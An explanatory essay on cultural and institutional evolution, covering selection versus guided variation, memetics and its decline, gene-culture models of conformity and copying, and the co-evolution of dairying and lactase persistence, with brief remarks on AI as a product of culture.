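# Cultural and institutional evolution as a driver of long-run change, and its bearing on AI

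## What does it mean for ideas and institutions to evolve?

Cultural evolution is change in the mix of socially learned ideas, practices and institutions in a population. People learn something socially when they get it from others, through imitation, teaching, conversation or reading, rather than inheriting it genetically or working it out alone. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, includes beliefs, skills, languages, norms and institutional rules among the things people learn socially.

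Nobody doubts that this mix changes, but people dispute whether much of the change comes about by selection, the process Charles Darwin used to explain why organisms fit their surroundings. Nettle's *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) uses "cultural evolutionary thinking" for any attempt to work out what individual learning adds up to across a population. It uses "cultural Darwinism" for the narrower view that the result is Darwinian selection, which some students of cultural evolution loudly reject. Neither view implies progress. According to Mesoudi, social scientists of the early twentieth century dropped the study of cultural evolution partly because of its links with eugenics and partly because they wrongly took evolution to mean a climb through fixed stages.

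### Three conditions, none of them about genes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote one of the most quoted summaries of what selection requires. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differences in spread). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, that the summary contains nothing about genes. Darwin's own version predates genetics, but Lewontin treated genes as optional even though he was a geneticist. The summary also does not require variation to be random.

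The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes natural selection as "substrate-neutral" because it requires offspring to resemble their parents, whatever the reason for the resemblance. Learners can therefore take the place of offspring. People hold different cultural variants, which are competing versions of a belief, practice, norm or design, and those who learn from them tend to acquire similar versions. Some variants gain more learners, or last longer, than others. The copying can be rough. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

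### A variant that gains a few more learners

Take 1,000 fishermen, of whom 100 tie a new knot and 900 an old one. Each user of the new knot passes it on to 1.2 learners on average, and each user of the old knot to 1.0. The next round then has 120 users of the new knot and 900 of the old, so the new knot's share has gone from 10% to 120/1,020, or 11.8%. Biologists write the same sum as a rule, the replicator dynamics:

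p′ = pW<sub>A</sub> / (pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>)

Here p is the variant's current share, p′ is its share after one round, and W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> are the average numbers of learners per holder of variants A and B.

The ratio of new knots to old starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. The new knot's share is 21.7% after five rounds, 40.8% after ten, and just short of half after twelve. Another twelve rounds bring it to about 90%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so 2.4 learners against 2.0 would give the same shares. With a smaller advantage, 1.02 learners against 1.0, the new knot still reaches half, but it takes about 111 rounds.

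The rule assumes perfect copying, rounds that each replace the last all at once, and no arrivals from outside. Godfrey-Smith calls it an idealisation even for bacteria. The rule also works the same way whether the 1.2 arises because the new knot holds better or because the best-liked fishermen happen to use it.

### Telling selection from chance, alteration and choice

Whether a rise from 10% to 11.8% is evidence of selection depends on the number of learners. Suppose that there are only 100, and that each picks a teacher at random, with no preference for either knot. Chance alone would then typically shift the new knot's share by 3 percentage points, so a rise of 1.8 points would be unremarkable. Among a million learners the typical shift is 0.03 points, so the same rise would be very unlikely to be luck. Such chance change is called random drift, and it matters most where few people carry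 a skill. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, give the example of a small society with a handful of boat-builders. If all of them happen to die young, or have tempers that put off apprentices, the society loses boat-building even though nobody preferred to do without boats.

Guided variation, the deliberate or learned changes that people make to a variant before they pass it on, is harder to spot. Suppose both knots gain exactly 1.0 learners per holder, but one in fifty of the people who learn the old knot modifies it and arrives at the new one. Eighteen of the 900 switch, so the new knot's share again rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first round, this time without any selection. By round twelve, guided variation has brought the share to only 29%, whereas selection had brought it to half.

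An equation by George Price, a theorist of evolution, splits any such change into its two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(z, W) + E<sub>W</sub>(Δz)

The left side is the change in the population's average of a trait z. The first term on the right is the part of that change due to selection. It is the covariance between a person's trait and W, the number of learners that person has relative to the average, and it is positive when people with more of the trait attract more learners. The second term is the average difference in the trait between learners and their teachers, with more weight on teachers who have more learners. If the new knot scores 1 and the old knot 0, the rise of 1.8 points is entirely in the first term when the new knot gains extra learners, and entirely in the second when people tinker.

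*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that different causes can produce the same cultural trend. It simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five singers from the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, singers of simpler songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their models at random but occasionally forgot a surprising turn and filled in something more obvious. In a third, learners forgot in the same way, but singers of difficult songs had the most prestige and attracted the most learners. The songs became simpler in all three runs, along nearly identical curves, because in the third run forgetting outweighed selection for difficult songs. A steady cultural trend towards a useful or easy form is therefore not enough to identify its cause. In genetics it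 is much safer to infer selection from such a trend, because DNA copying has no comparable bias towards useful changes.

Individual choice alone need not involve selection either. When it rains and people open their umbrellas, the share of open umbrellas rises, but nobody has learned from anyone else, so there is no inheritance. Choice contributes to selection when people choose among variants that others already hold, and still others then learn from them. Richerson and Boyd call such choosing "biased transmission" and reserve "natural selection" for what happens to the carriers of a variant. They give the example of drink-driving, where drivers who drink die more often and so are no longer there for others to imitate. In the wider sense, selection covers both the choosing and the deaths, since both leave some variants more widely copied than others.

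### Spread, children and welfare

A variant's cultural fitness is how well it spreads and persists. Genetic fitness is success in leaving children and later descendants, and human welfare is how well people's lives go. Lewontin's conditions don't imply any link between the three, and much loose talk about "successful" cultures comes from confusing them. The confusion is common enough even within the field that Micheletti (2020) distinguishes cultural selection that works through effects on survival and reproduction from cultural selection that works through social transmission (*Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission and adaptive explanations*).

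Small families are the standard case in which the measures give different results. Women in nineteenth-century Italy went from having about five children on average to about two, and over the past 200 years family size has also fallen among people of very different religions and economies. The small family has been extremely successful as a cultural variant, but not genetically. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) summarizes research from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which found that having few children raised the social and economic success of descendants for up to four generations but reduced their total number. This suggests that the descendants were better off, although wealth is not quite the same as welfare.

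A practice can spread even when its carriers have fewer children because, as Richerson and Boyd observe, other people can imitate the childless. Nettle adds that where prestigious careers compete with parenthood, the people others copy will tend to have small families. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, discusses this explanation alongside several competing ones, including that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and that market economies reward parents who have fewer children and educate each one more. She suspects that the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility have different causes. The evidence she reviews firmly establishes that a way of life can become nearly universal without maximising anyone's descendants, but it does not prove that imitation drove the decline in fertility.

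A habit can also have high cultural fitness without making anyone better off. Drink-driving, for example, persists if friends pick it up from each other faster than accidents remove those who do it.

Evolutionary models help us calculate the combined effect of many small choices, which is hard to judge by intuition. This is the best answer to a sceptic who says ordinary social science can already report that women chose smaller families because their friends had. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled the shift to smaller families in Italy. It took a model to work out how these women learned from others. If they had simply adopted the most common family size around them, small families could not have replaced large ones, so they must have been ready to take up the preference when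 only a few of their acquaintances held it.

### What would be inherited?

People pass on knots by showing each other how to tie them. Other parts of culture are passed on in less obvious ways, and "inheritance" has to be used in a broader sense to include them.

An idea is a belief, plan or design that one person can convey to another. A learner inherits it by acquiring a recognisably similar one. A meaning is what people take a word, symbol or practice to stand for, and it can change while the thing itself stays the same. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of ripped jeans, which have stood for poverty, punk rebellion and fashion. Someone can copy the jeans without inheriting their meaning, which people learn by seeing who wears them, where, and how others react.

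A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, backed by approval and blame. Children and newcomers inherit it by learning both the behaviour and what others will blame them for. An institution is a set of shared rules and expectations that structures behaviour, such as marriage, property or a court system. Institutions are inherited largely collectively, because each new generation enters rules that are already in force and that schools and courts maintain. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, which made overtaking dangerous because most of their cars also had the steering wheel on the left. Driving on the right was the better variant, but drivers could adopt it safely only if they all switched together.

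An organisation is a particular body of people with members, roles and resources. Marriage is an institution, while a parish church that performs weddings is an organisation. Organisations pass on their practices when new staff learn the work from existing staff, and when people found new organisations. Richerson and Boyd note that the founders of a city or a corporation use existing institutions to charter it, and that employees of the best companies take what they have learned to start-ups.

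Inheritance describes some of these cases better than others. Children learn the sounds of their native language early, without debate, and seldom change them much afterwards. But Nettle points out that adults revise their political opinions for decades as they argue with one another, so no one is clearly the ancestor or the descendant. When influence runs both ways like this, it is hard even to say what a variant's fitness is.

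### From Darwin's words to three traditions

Darwin applied selection to culture. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he endorsed the linguist Max Müller's view that "a struggle for life is constantly going on amongst the words" of every language, with shorter and easier forms gaining ground. Darwin insisted that this was literally natural selection. He may have been wrong about the cause, since words could get shorter because speakers shorten them, as with Nettle's songs.

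The modern form of the idea owes most to the psychologist Donald Campbell. In 1960 he described the growth of knowledge as blind variation with selective retention. People try things without knowing beforehand which will work, and keep what does. In an address printed in the journal *Zygon*, Campbell called his theory "hard-line neo-Darwinian" for biological and social evolution alike. His 1965 essay on sociocultural change, as Richerson and Boyd summarise it, made four claims:

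- Darwinian methods suit the study of culture, even though culture, unlike genes, lets people pass on what they have learned in their own lifetimes.
- Genes and culture influence each other, because people pick and alter what they learn by rules that are partly genetic, such as the senses of pleasure and pain.
- Natural selection remains the master force, since it shaped those rules. Campbell called them "vicarious selectors": they tend to favour what selection would favour if it had to act.
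- Selection also acts on culture directly, as with the drinking drivers.

The last two claims are in tension. If evolved minds choose which practices to adopt, culture should mostly serve genetic fitness. But if selection acts on culture directly, practices can spread even when they don't serve genetic fitness. Having small families may be one such practice.

Three traditions developed around these problems. Memetics began in 1976 with Richard Dawkins's proposal that ideas are replicators, copied from mind to mind as genes are copied from body to body. Gene-culture theory, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman and then Boyd and Richerson formalized mathematically, models genetic and cultural inheritance together, including whom people copy. Evolutionary economics, in Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 version, treats firms as carriers of routines, which are repeated ways of working that competition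 eliminates or spreads.

The spread of a knot through a fishing village is a small example of cultural evolution. The larger claim is that, over centuries, selection determines which norms, firms and states exist more than anyone's intentions do. Artificial intelligence is a new case for that claim. Jansson describes language models and recommender algorithms as products of culture that now filter and recombine it, and Mesoudi lists among the field's open questions whether AI is a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution. Does selection among ideas and institutions steer long-run change, and will it steer the development of AI?

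## Are ideas copied like genes?

A new knot can spread by selection even if every fisherman ties it a little differently. Memetics, the study of culture as a population of memes, is based on the stronger claim that ideas are replicators, copied closely enough each time for differences between versions to build up over many copies, as they do in genes.

### A second replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which mostly explains evolution as competition among genes. He wanted another example of a replicator to show that his argument did not depend on DNA, and he found it in things people imitate, such as tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches. Aunger's *What's the matter with memes?* lists the qualities Dawkins expected of a successful replicator. People have to copy it accurately and often, and each copy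 has to last long enough to be copied in turn.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who benefits ("Cui bono?") from a cultural practice. The obvious candidates are the people who follow it and the group they belong to, but memetics adds the practice itself. Memes have no wishes, so a practice "benefits" only in the sense that more copies of it come to exist. Memes are "selfish" in the same limited sense as genes.

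The psychologist Susan Blackmore took the idea furthest. In *Gene and Meme* (2018), she describes people as "meme machines" whose brains and technology copy whatever is good at getting copied, regardless of the consequences. She has also argued that memes enlarged the human brain. In her account, once our ancestors could imitate, the best imitators had an advantage, so genes for better imitation spread, even if some of the habits people imitated were useless. She briefly considers whether technology might carry a third replicator, after genes and memes.

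Blackmore calls a group of memes that spread better together a memeplex. A religion might combine a story about the afterlife, a rule about diet, some hymns and a duty to convert others. The duty leads believers to pass on the whole package, including parts that would not have spread alone. Chvaja (2020) argues in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* that most memeticists, without enough evidence, centred the theory on cases like this, in which an idea supposedly flourishes at the expense of its carriers' reproduction.

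### Where one meme ends

Critics have long complained that culture does not come in discrete pieces. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that thought is "not granular". According to Whiten (2001), in *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch argued that any count of the memes in a farmer's knowledge of the weather would be arbitrary.

Dennett answered that a meme is the smallest element that replicates itself reliably and prolifically. The first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony qualify because people reproduce them without the rest of the symphony. The whole symphony also qualifies because people copy recordings of it. A single blob of pink paint is too small to qualify, and an entire gallery is too large. This definition works for symphonies and paintings, but it does not help much with the farmer, who probably never learned about the weather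 in units that anyone else would recognise.

A better answer is that selection doesn't require units. Biologists successfully modelled the evolution of height long before they knew about DNA, and they still model it without counting genes. Variants do have to be alternatives to one another, but they only need to serve the same purpose to qualify. Gil-White (2005), in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, gives the example of the tennis serve. Whatever a player does to start a point competes with other ways of starting a point, regardless of where in the brain each player stores it. This answer lets researchers still study culture in Darwinian terms, but it gives up the close analogy with genes.

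### Rebuilding a story

A more damaging objection, from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is that people mostly do not copy ideas at all. A child learning the word "dog" can imitate the sound, but she cannot observe the meaning. When an adult points at a terrier and says "what a nice dog!", she has to work out that the word covers poodles and excludes cats. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, use this case to distinguish copying the sound from reconstructing the meaning. They add that a student who sees a lecturer misspell a word will usually write it correctly in her own notes instead of copying the mistake.

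People also repair stories in this way when they retell them. Suppose someone telling *Little Red Riding Hood* has the girl rescued from the wolf's belly but forgets the grandmother. According to an account of Sperber's example on the website Edge, the next teller will probably put the grandmother's rescue back, perhaps without noticing that it was missing, because the story makes better sense that way. The version with both rescues is a cultural attractor, a form that people's reconstructions tend towards. In Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), Sperber observes that the tale would be easier to remember if it ended when the wolf ate the girl, but that a happy ending is too strong an attractor.

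A stable tradition is not evidence of accurate copying. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber points out that a chain of similar items, each causing the next, may involve no inheritance. He compares two chains in which each person copies the previous person's drawing. A random scribble degenerates along the chain, while a wobbly five-pointed star becomes neater. People already know what a star looks like, so the information that makes their drawings alike comes from that knowledge rather than from the drawing they copy. Aunger makes the transfer of information from original to copy one of his four conditions for replication, along with causation, similarity, and a period in which both exist.

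Dawkins drew the opposite conclusion from the star. He thought it showed how learning makes the transmission of memes more faithful, because people can correct small errors in familiar shapes and words. Both accounts fit the drawings. But Dawkins's account relies on knowledge the drawers already had, and it doesn't explain how they got it. Some of that knowledge is cultural, though some may not be.

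Some attractors are physical rather than psychological. The entry on cultural attraction in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, discusses dry stone walls, which people build in similar ways around the world. Nobody can learn the craft by imitation alone, because every stone has a different shape, but gravity and the local rock push builders towards the same solutions.

### Strong attractors and weak selection

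Selection can still play a role even if reconstruction is powerful. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, two leading gene-culture theorists, show this mathematically in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They grant Sperber's premises and find that his conclusion that selection has nothing left to do does not follow.

One of their examples is belief about the Moon, placed on a scale from 0 (the Moon is a conscious being with moods and intentions) to 1 (it is a big rock). Mixed beliefs fall in between, such as the belief that physics moves the Moon but its colour expresses its mood. These are awkward to think, so people who meet one reconstruct it as something closer to 0 or 1. In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, each learner moved half the distance from the belief they encountered to an attractor, which was 1 for beliefs above 0.6 and 0 for beliefs below it. A chain of learners that began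 with a person at 0.8 therefore moved to 0.9 and then 0.95, while a chain that began at 0.4 moved to 0.2 and then 0.1.

No one in these chains copies another person's belief exactly. Yet after a few rounds almost everyone is close to 0 or 1, and every learner is on the same side as the teacher, so learners inherit the side almost perfectly.

Henrich and Boyd then add weak selection. People at 1 attract 105 learners for every 100 that people at 0 attract, perhaps because they are more successful. Once the two clusters have formed, the share of people who think the Moon is a rock approximately follows the replicator dynamics, the same rule as the share of new knots. If beliefs start out evenly spread, 40% of people begin on the rock side. By this rule they become a majority after nine rounds and reach about 90% after 53. When Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people, the average of ten runs stayed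 close to this prediction, although random drift made single runs vary. Attraction was by far the stronger force, but it only reduced the possible beliefs to two, and weak selection determined which of them took over.

The result depends on there being at least two attractors. If every teller of *Little Red Riding Hood* drifts towards the same ending, selection has no alternatives to act on and Sperber's explanation is sufficient. The result also depends on learners never crossing the dividing line between attractors. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that attraction is probabilistic, and that attraction and selection then both affect the final outcome.

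A small change to the Moon example shows why. Suppose that in each round 10% of those who learn from a rock-believer conclude that the Moon is a person, while only 2% of those who learn from a person-believer conclude that it is a rock. With no selection, the rock-believers settle at 17% of the population. With the same 5% advantage as before, they settle at 23%, still far short of everyone. A model alone therefore can't settle the argument without measurements of how often people cross between attractors, and the answer will differ between folk tales and farming contracts. According to the OECS entry, researchers now commonly agree that both processes can matter, but dispute how much each does.

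### Can sloppy copying preserve anything?

Sperber also argued that stories are copied too inaccurately for any advantage to accumulate. A gene might mutate once in a million copyings, so even a tiny advantage has time to add up, whereas a story changes nearly every time someone tells it. Gil-White accepts that memes mutate in every transmission but calls replication a "red herring", arguing that what counts is how large the changes are and how strongly they tend in one direction.

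Henrich and Boyd show that a population can preserve a belief even when individuals often copy it wrongly. Suppose everyone holds belief A rather than B, and learners misread any given person's belief one time in five. If each learner learns from one person, A's share falls to 80% after one round, 68% after two and 61% after three, and the tradition is soon lost. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, A's share falls only to about 98% in the first round and settles at about 97%, because a learner is misled only when several misreadings coincide. Two populations that start with different beliefs can then stay different indefinitely. This correction is less precise than DNA copying, and only fairly strong selection can overcome the tendency to adopt the majority belief. Henrich and Boyd think cultural selection is usually strong, because innovations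 spread over decades rather than millennia.

Skills can even improve when no two people ever do anything identically. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and a few do better than their model by luck or a fortunate mistake. The average skill changes in each round by

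Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

When there are more learners, the luckiest is likely to exceed the rest by more, and everyone imitates that person next. If the typical shortfall is five times the spread in learners' results, skill improves in groups of more than about 83. If it is seven times the spread, the group must exceed about 616. Inconsistent learning therefore helps skill improve, though Sperber's argument would suggest the opposite.

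These models make a good case for cultural selection, but not for memes. Aunger takes them to show that traditions can persist and improve without replicators, so the stability of culture is no longer a reason to believe in memes.

### "It spread because it was fit"

Another complaint is that memetic explanations are circular. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on memetics, Aunger reports the charge that memeticists seem to say the fittest memes are those that survive and reproduce. If the only evidence that a song was fit is that it became popular, its fitness cannot explain its popularity.

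Biologists face the same difficulty and avoid it by naming the trait responsible. The claim that finches with thick beaks left more young because thick beaks crack hard seeds is not circular, because biologists can measure beaks and seeds before counting the young. Memeticists can likewise predict, for instance, that people will pass on a rumour more often if it includes a threat. The writer Richard Brodie proposed that memes succeed by appealing to anger, fear, hunger or lust. But someone who looks only at successful ideas will nearly always find one of the four, so the list explains little until it has been used to predict some failures. Much of what memeticists wrote using the theory of selection is therefore circular, although the theory itself is not.

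### Evolution without selection

The psychologist Liane Gabora rejects cultural selection for a different reason. In *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024), she agrees that culture evolves, in that changes build on earlier ones, tend to become more useful and have no fixed limit, but she denies that Darwin's theory explains this. Darwin had to explain how species adapt even though organisms do not pass on what they acquire in life. A mother's tattoo does not appear on her baby, because the cells that become eggs and sperm carry an uninterpreted copy of the instructions for building a body, sheltered from what happens to the body. Culture has no such sheltered code, so it can pass on acquired changes. For example, once someone had put a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles.

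Cultural variation is also not random, because people invent by analogy and by combining things from unrelated fields, as with alarm clocks shaped like Mickey Mouse. A good idea can bring an improvement at once, without generations of weeding out worse ones. In Gabora's alternative, self-other reorganisation, what evolves is each person's worldview, the web of beliefs, memories and habits through which they interpret things. People rearrange this web when something new does not fit, and they express the result in what they say and make. This prompts others to rearrange their own worldviews, so everyone changes without anyone having to be outcompeted.

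Gabora's premises are largely right, but they don't exclude selection. Lewontin's three conditions don't require variation to be random or acquired traits to be lost, and Price's equation allows both selection and alteration in the same population. Blackmore adds that the distinction between acquired and inherited traits presupposes a division between instructions and product, which much of culture lacks. For example, someone who picks up a tune by ear copies the product directly. Gabora's stronger argument is that fast, purposeful invention can overwhelm the effects of selection, as forgetting did among Nettle's simulated singers.

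She also has some evidence that inventors' thinking leaves traces in history. She and her colleagues reconstructed the lineages of Baltic psalteries, a family of stringed instruments, and of early American projectile points. A method that included what the objects meant to people, and the thinking that led from one to the next, matched the known places and dates better than methods based on visible features alone. This shows that conceptual links matter to cultural descent, but it doesn't rule out that some psalteries were copied more than others.

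### How memetics faded

In 2001 Whiten gave memetics five to ten years to produce real scientific results. The online *Journal of Memetics*, founded in 1997, closed in 2005 after publishing 41 original studies. In its commemorative issue, Bruce Edmonds blamed "a lack of quality submissions" and conceded that memetics had lost the competition with other evolutionary accounts of culture. He counted only 41 articles that had used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004 in the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. Kate Distin, who had defended memes in *The Selfish Meme*, published another book on cultural evolution in 2011 but kept the word out of her main text because she believed most readers would not accept it.

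Chvaja attributes the failure to the theory's origins. In genetics, Mendel's experiments on peas came first, and the discovery of DNA's structure supplied a physical basis decades later. Memeticists started with a general idea of replicators, taken from an established science, and then looked for something physical that fit it. Some identified memes with patterns of neurons. Others identified them with pots, songs and books, and treated ideas as by-products. Dawkins at first included both, but in 1982 he restricted memes to information in the brain. Gene-culture theorists did not try to settle what the units of culture were. They built small mathematical models of when it is beneficial to learn from others, and derived predictions that anthropologists and psychologists could test. Memeticists insisted that ideas spread independently of their carriers' biological interests, and they had little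 to say about where a given practice should be common or rare.

Chvaja acknowledges that these counts measure how many researchers a theory attracted, not whether it is true. He also allows for other causes, such as the habit of publishing memetics in popular books without peer review. But other evidence supports his diagnosis. The philosopher David Hull, who sympathised with memetics, had urged memeticists to postpone definitions and get results. Aunger found only one limited body of empirical work, on how elements of birdsong become more or less common, and concluded that a definition of "meme" precise enough to test would leave few memes to study. Even Dennett doubted that a science could trace the descent of memes, because clever people often invent the same thing separately. Blackmore admits in *Memetics does provide a useful way* that no thriving science of memetics exists. In 2019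 she wondered whether memetics differed from gene-culture theory at all, and wrote that if it didn't, she "might as well give up on memetics".

### What an idea's spread does for the idea

Dennett's question is still worth asking, although the theory has not lasted. Gene-culture theorists also accept that some practices spread even though they harm the people who adopt them, and explaining such a practice means asking which of its features lead people to pass it on. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain is an easy case, because it does nothing for its readers. One can test whether the threat makes people forward the letter by removing it and counting how many still do. Gil-White thinks that only rather specialised memes are like this. For most ideas, the answer will involve what people want, whom they admire and what they find easy to reconstruct, so the question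 is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses.

The word "meme" is itself an example. Its main rival in the early 1980s was "culturgen", coined by Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson. When Dawkins searched the web in 1998, "memetic" appeared on about 5,000 pages and "culturgen" on 20. Seven years later, as the journal was closing, Aunger found more than 168,000 pages for "memetic" and 537 for "culturgen". He suggests that "meme" may have won because it is easier to say and combines well with other words, or because millions of people had read *The Selfish Gene*.

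## How does culture spread between people, and does it change faster than genes?

In gene-culture theory, how a practice spreads depends on how people choose what and whom to copy. The models below build on Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

### Working it out, or copying

*Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Henrich, 2001) explains guided variation with an example like this one. A farmer who grows one variety of wheat sows a small patch with another. If the patch yields much more, the farmer switches; otherwise, the farmer keeps the old variety. The farmer's children learn to grow whichever variety the farm uses. The better wheat spreads because farmers test it, and passing it on to their children only preserves the result.

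People also choose among existing practices, favouring some for their content because they taste better, work better or are easier to remember. Henrich's example is cooking oil, which spreads rapidly even through remote villages that advertising does not reach. People also copy those they admire, even in ways unrelated to the reason for their admiration. Some Americans would shave their heads because Michael Jordan did, although his hairstyle probably didn't make him better at basketball.

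Finally, people copy the majority. Conformity in this sense means being more likely to adopt a common behaviour than its frequency alone would predict. If 70% of a village ties the new knot, a learner who copies one villager at random has a 70% chance of learning it, while a learner who copies the majority of three random villagers has a 78.4% chance, so the knot becomes even more common. *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online modelling tutorial, works through this case and cites three experimental studies in which people conformed in this way.

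Testing and copying produce different patterns over time. Suppose that each year 5% of the farmers who still grow the old wheat run a trial that convinces them to switch. The new wheat gains 5 percentage points in the first year, 4.75 in the second, and less every year after. Copying starts slowly because there is hardly anyone to copy, then speeds up, and slows again when few farmers remain to convert, so the graph of adoption is S-shaped. Henrich points out that S-curves dominate a literature of more than 3,000 studies of how innovations spread. Hybrid maize, for example, took nine years to reach 20% of farmers in two Iowa communities and only six more to reach 99%.

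Henrich inferred that new practices spread mainly through copying. The inference is reasonable but not secure. In *Model 3*, another chapter of the tutorial, Mesoudi cautions that many processes produce S-curves, sometimes including people learning entirely on their own. For instance, if the hybrid seed had become better or cheaper each year, farmers could have switched slowly at first and then quickly, without watching their neighbours.

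### When can a rare practice spread?

One rule can combine the pull of a practice's content with the pull of the majority:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

As before, p is the variant's share now and p′ is its share after one round of learning. B measures the pull of content. In the fishing village, B = 0.1 means that a fisherman who ties the old knot and meets someone who ties the new one switches one time in ten. D measures the pull of conformity, from 0 for learners who copy one person at random to 1 for learners who always follow the majority of three people. Copying admired people has no separate term, but it can change B. B is larger if the best-liked fishermen tie the new knot, and smaller or even negative if they tie the old one.

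The factor p(1 − p) is there because copying changes nothing unless people who differ meet. The factor 2p − 1 is close to −1 when a variant is very rare, 0 when half the village has it, and close to 1 when nearly everyone does. Conformity therefore holds back rare variants and helps common ones.

Take 1,000 fishermen again, of whom 100 tie the new knot, and let B be 0.1. Without conformity, 90 of the other 900 meet a new-knot fisherman, 9 of them switch, and the total rises to 109. With D = 0.05 it rises only to about 105. With D = 0.2 it falls to about 95, although the new knot is exactly as attractive as before. The same sums for other starting points, still with B = 0.1, give these shares after one round:

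| Share now | D = 0 | D = 0.05 | D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.05% | 0.90% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 72.1% | 72.5% | 73.8% |

For a very rare variant, the square bracket is almost exactly B − D, so the variant spreads only if B exceeds D. Even then, conformity delays it. A knot that 1% of the village uses at first reaches half the village in about 48 rounds without conformity, but about 76 if D is 0.05.

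If D exceeds B, copying will spread the variant further only after something else has raised its share to ½(1 − B/D). With B = 0.1 and D = 0.2, that threshold is 25%. Henrich, who uses a slightly different version of the rule, notes that governments and other organisations sometimes pay people to adopt an innovation until it takes off, which they often expect to happen at between 20% and 30% of potential users. Conformity would explain such thresholds, but they can also arise without it, because some innovations, such as the telephone, are more useful when more people have them.

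### Why these habits usually pay, and how they do harm

Copying saves people from having to work everything out themselves. Someone who tested each step of making a bow would probably run out of food before finishing. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, even in the simplest foraging societies the essential tools are typically beyond what any individual could invent, and people benefit from them without understanding why they work.

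The habits that guide copying are shortcuts to good choices, much as a taste for salt and fat led our ancestors to nourishing food. A successful hunter is probably doing something right, so an onlooker who can't tell what it is does well to copy everything the hunter does. Copying the majority works well when testing and hard experience have already made the better practice more common.

Copying the majority does damage when the majority is wrong. If only 30% of a village has the better practice, a newcomer who follows the majority of three neighbours has a 21.6% chance of acquiring it, down from 30% without that rule. Likewise, an appetite for fat is no longer much of a guide to health where cooking oil is cheap. Copying admired people can also hinder the spread of a useful practice. Henrich suggests looking for cases in which only low-status people take up a beneficial practice at first,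 such as boiling drinking water. Others might then ignore it even though it prevents disease.

The rule also shows how a practice like drink-driving can spread, because B measures how appealing a variant is, whether or not it benefits people. Suppose there is no conformity, B is 0.1, and in every round a practice kills 2% of the people who follow it before anyone can learn from them. While the practice is rare, its share is multiplied by about 1.1 × 0.98 each round, so it still grows by nearly 8%. The habits of copying that spread it can be good for people on average and still carry this practice through most of the population.

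### Herders, milk and a gene

What people learn from one another can also change their genes, and the best-documented case is milk. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. Most people lose the ability to digest this sugar in childhood. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that large amounts of milk can give these people bloating and diarrhoea. Nearly 35% of the world's people still produce lactase as adults, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance*.

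A gene variant that keeps adults producing lactase is of little use to them if they have no milk. It became useful when people began to keep animals for milking and taught their children to do the same. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes how separate mutations with this effect arose in Europe and in Africa and became common in both. The same ability is unlikely to have spread twice by chance among people who kept dairy animals.

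*The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* uses DNA from ancient skeletons to estimate that the European variant began to spread about 6,000 years ago, with an advantage of 1.94% per generation. Under the replicator dynamics, if we ignore that people carry two copies of each gene, a variant with that advantage grows from 1% to about half of the population in 240 generations, which is 6,000 years at 25 years per generation.

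In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) found that signs of famine and disease, such as sharp swings in population and dense settlement, explained the rise of the variant for digesting milk in adulthood better than the amount of milk people used did. The usual explanation is that milk was valuable food for anyone who could digest it, so the variant should have spread most where people used the most milk. The study measured milk use from about 7,000 traces of fat in pottery, which came from more than 550 archaeological sites and covered 9,000 years. Europeans had used milk widely since the Neolithic, the period when farming began. Famine and disease probably mattered because milk can cause diarrhoea in people without the variant, which is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill a starving or sick one. The University of Bristol's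 *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* explains that people without the variant would then have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years.

Other geneticists favour a different explanation. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* links the variant to genes involved in vitamin D that were under selection in the same period, which suggests that the benefit of milk may have been calcium. The explanations differ on how milk helped the people who could digest it, but they all depend on dairying, which is a cultural practice.

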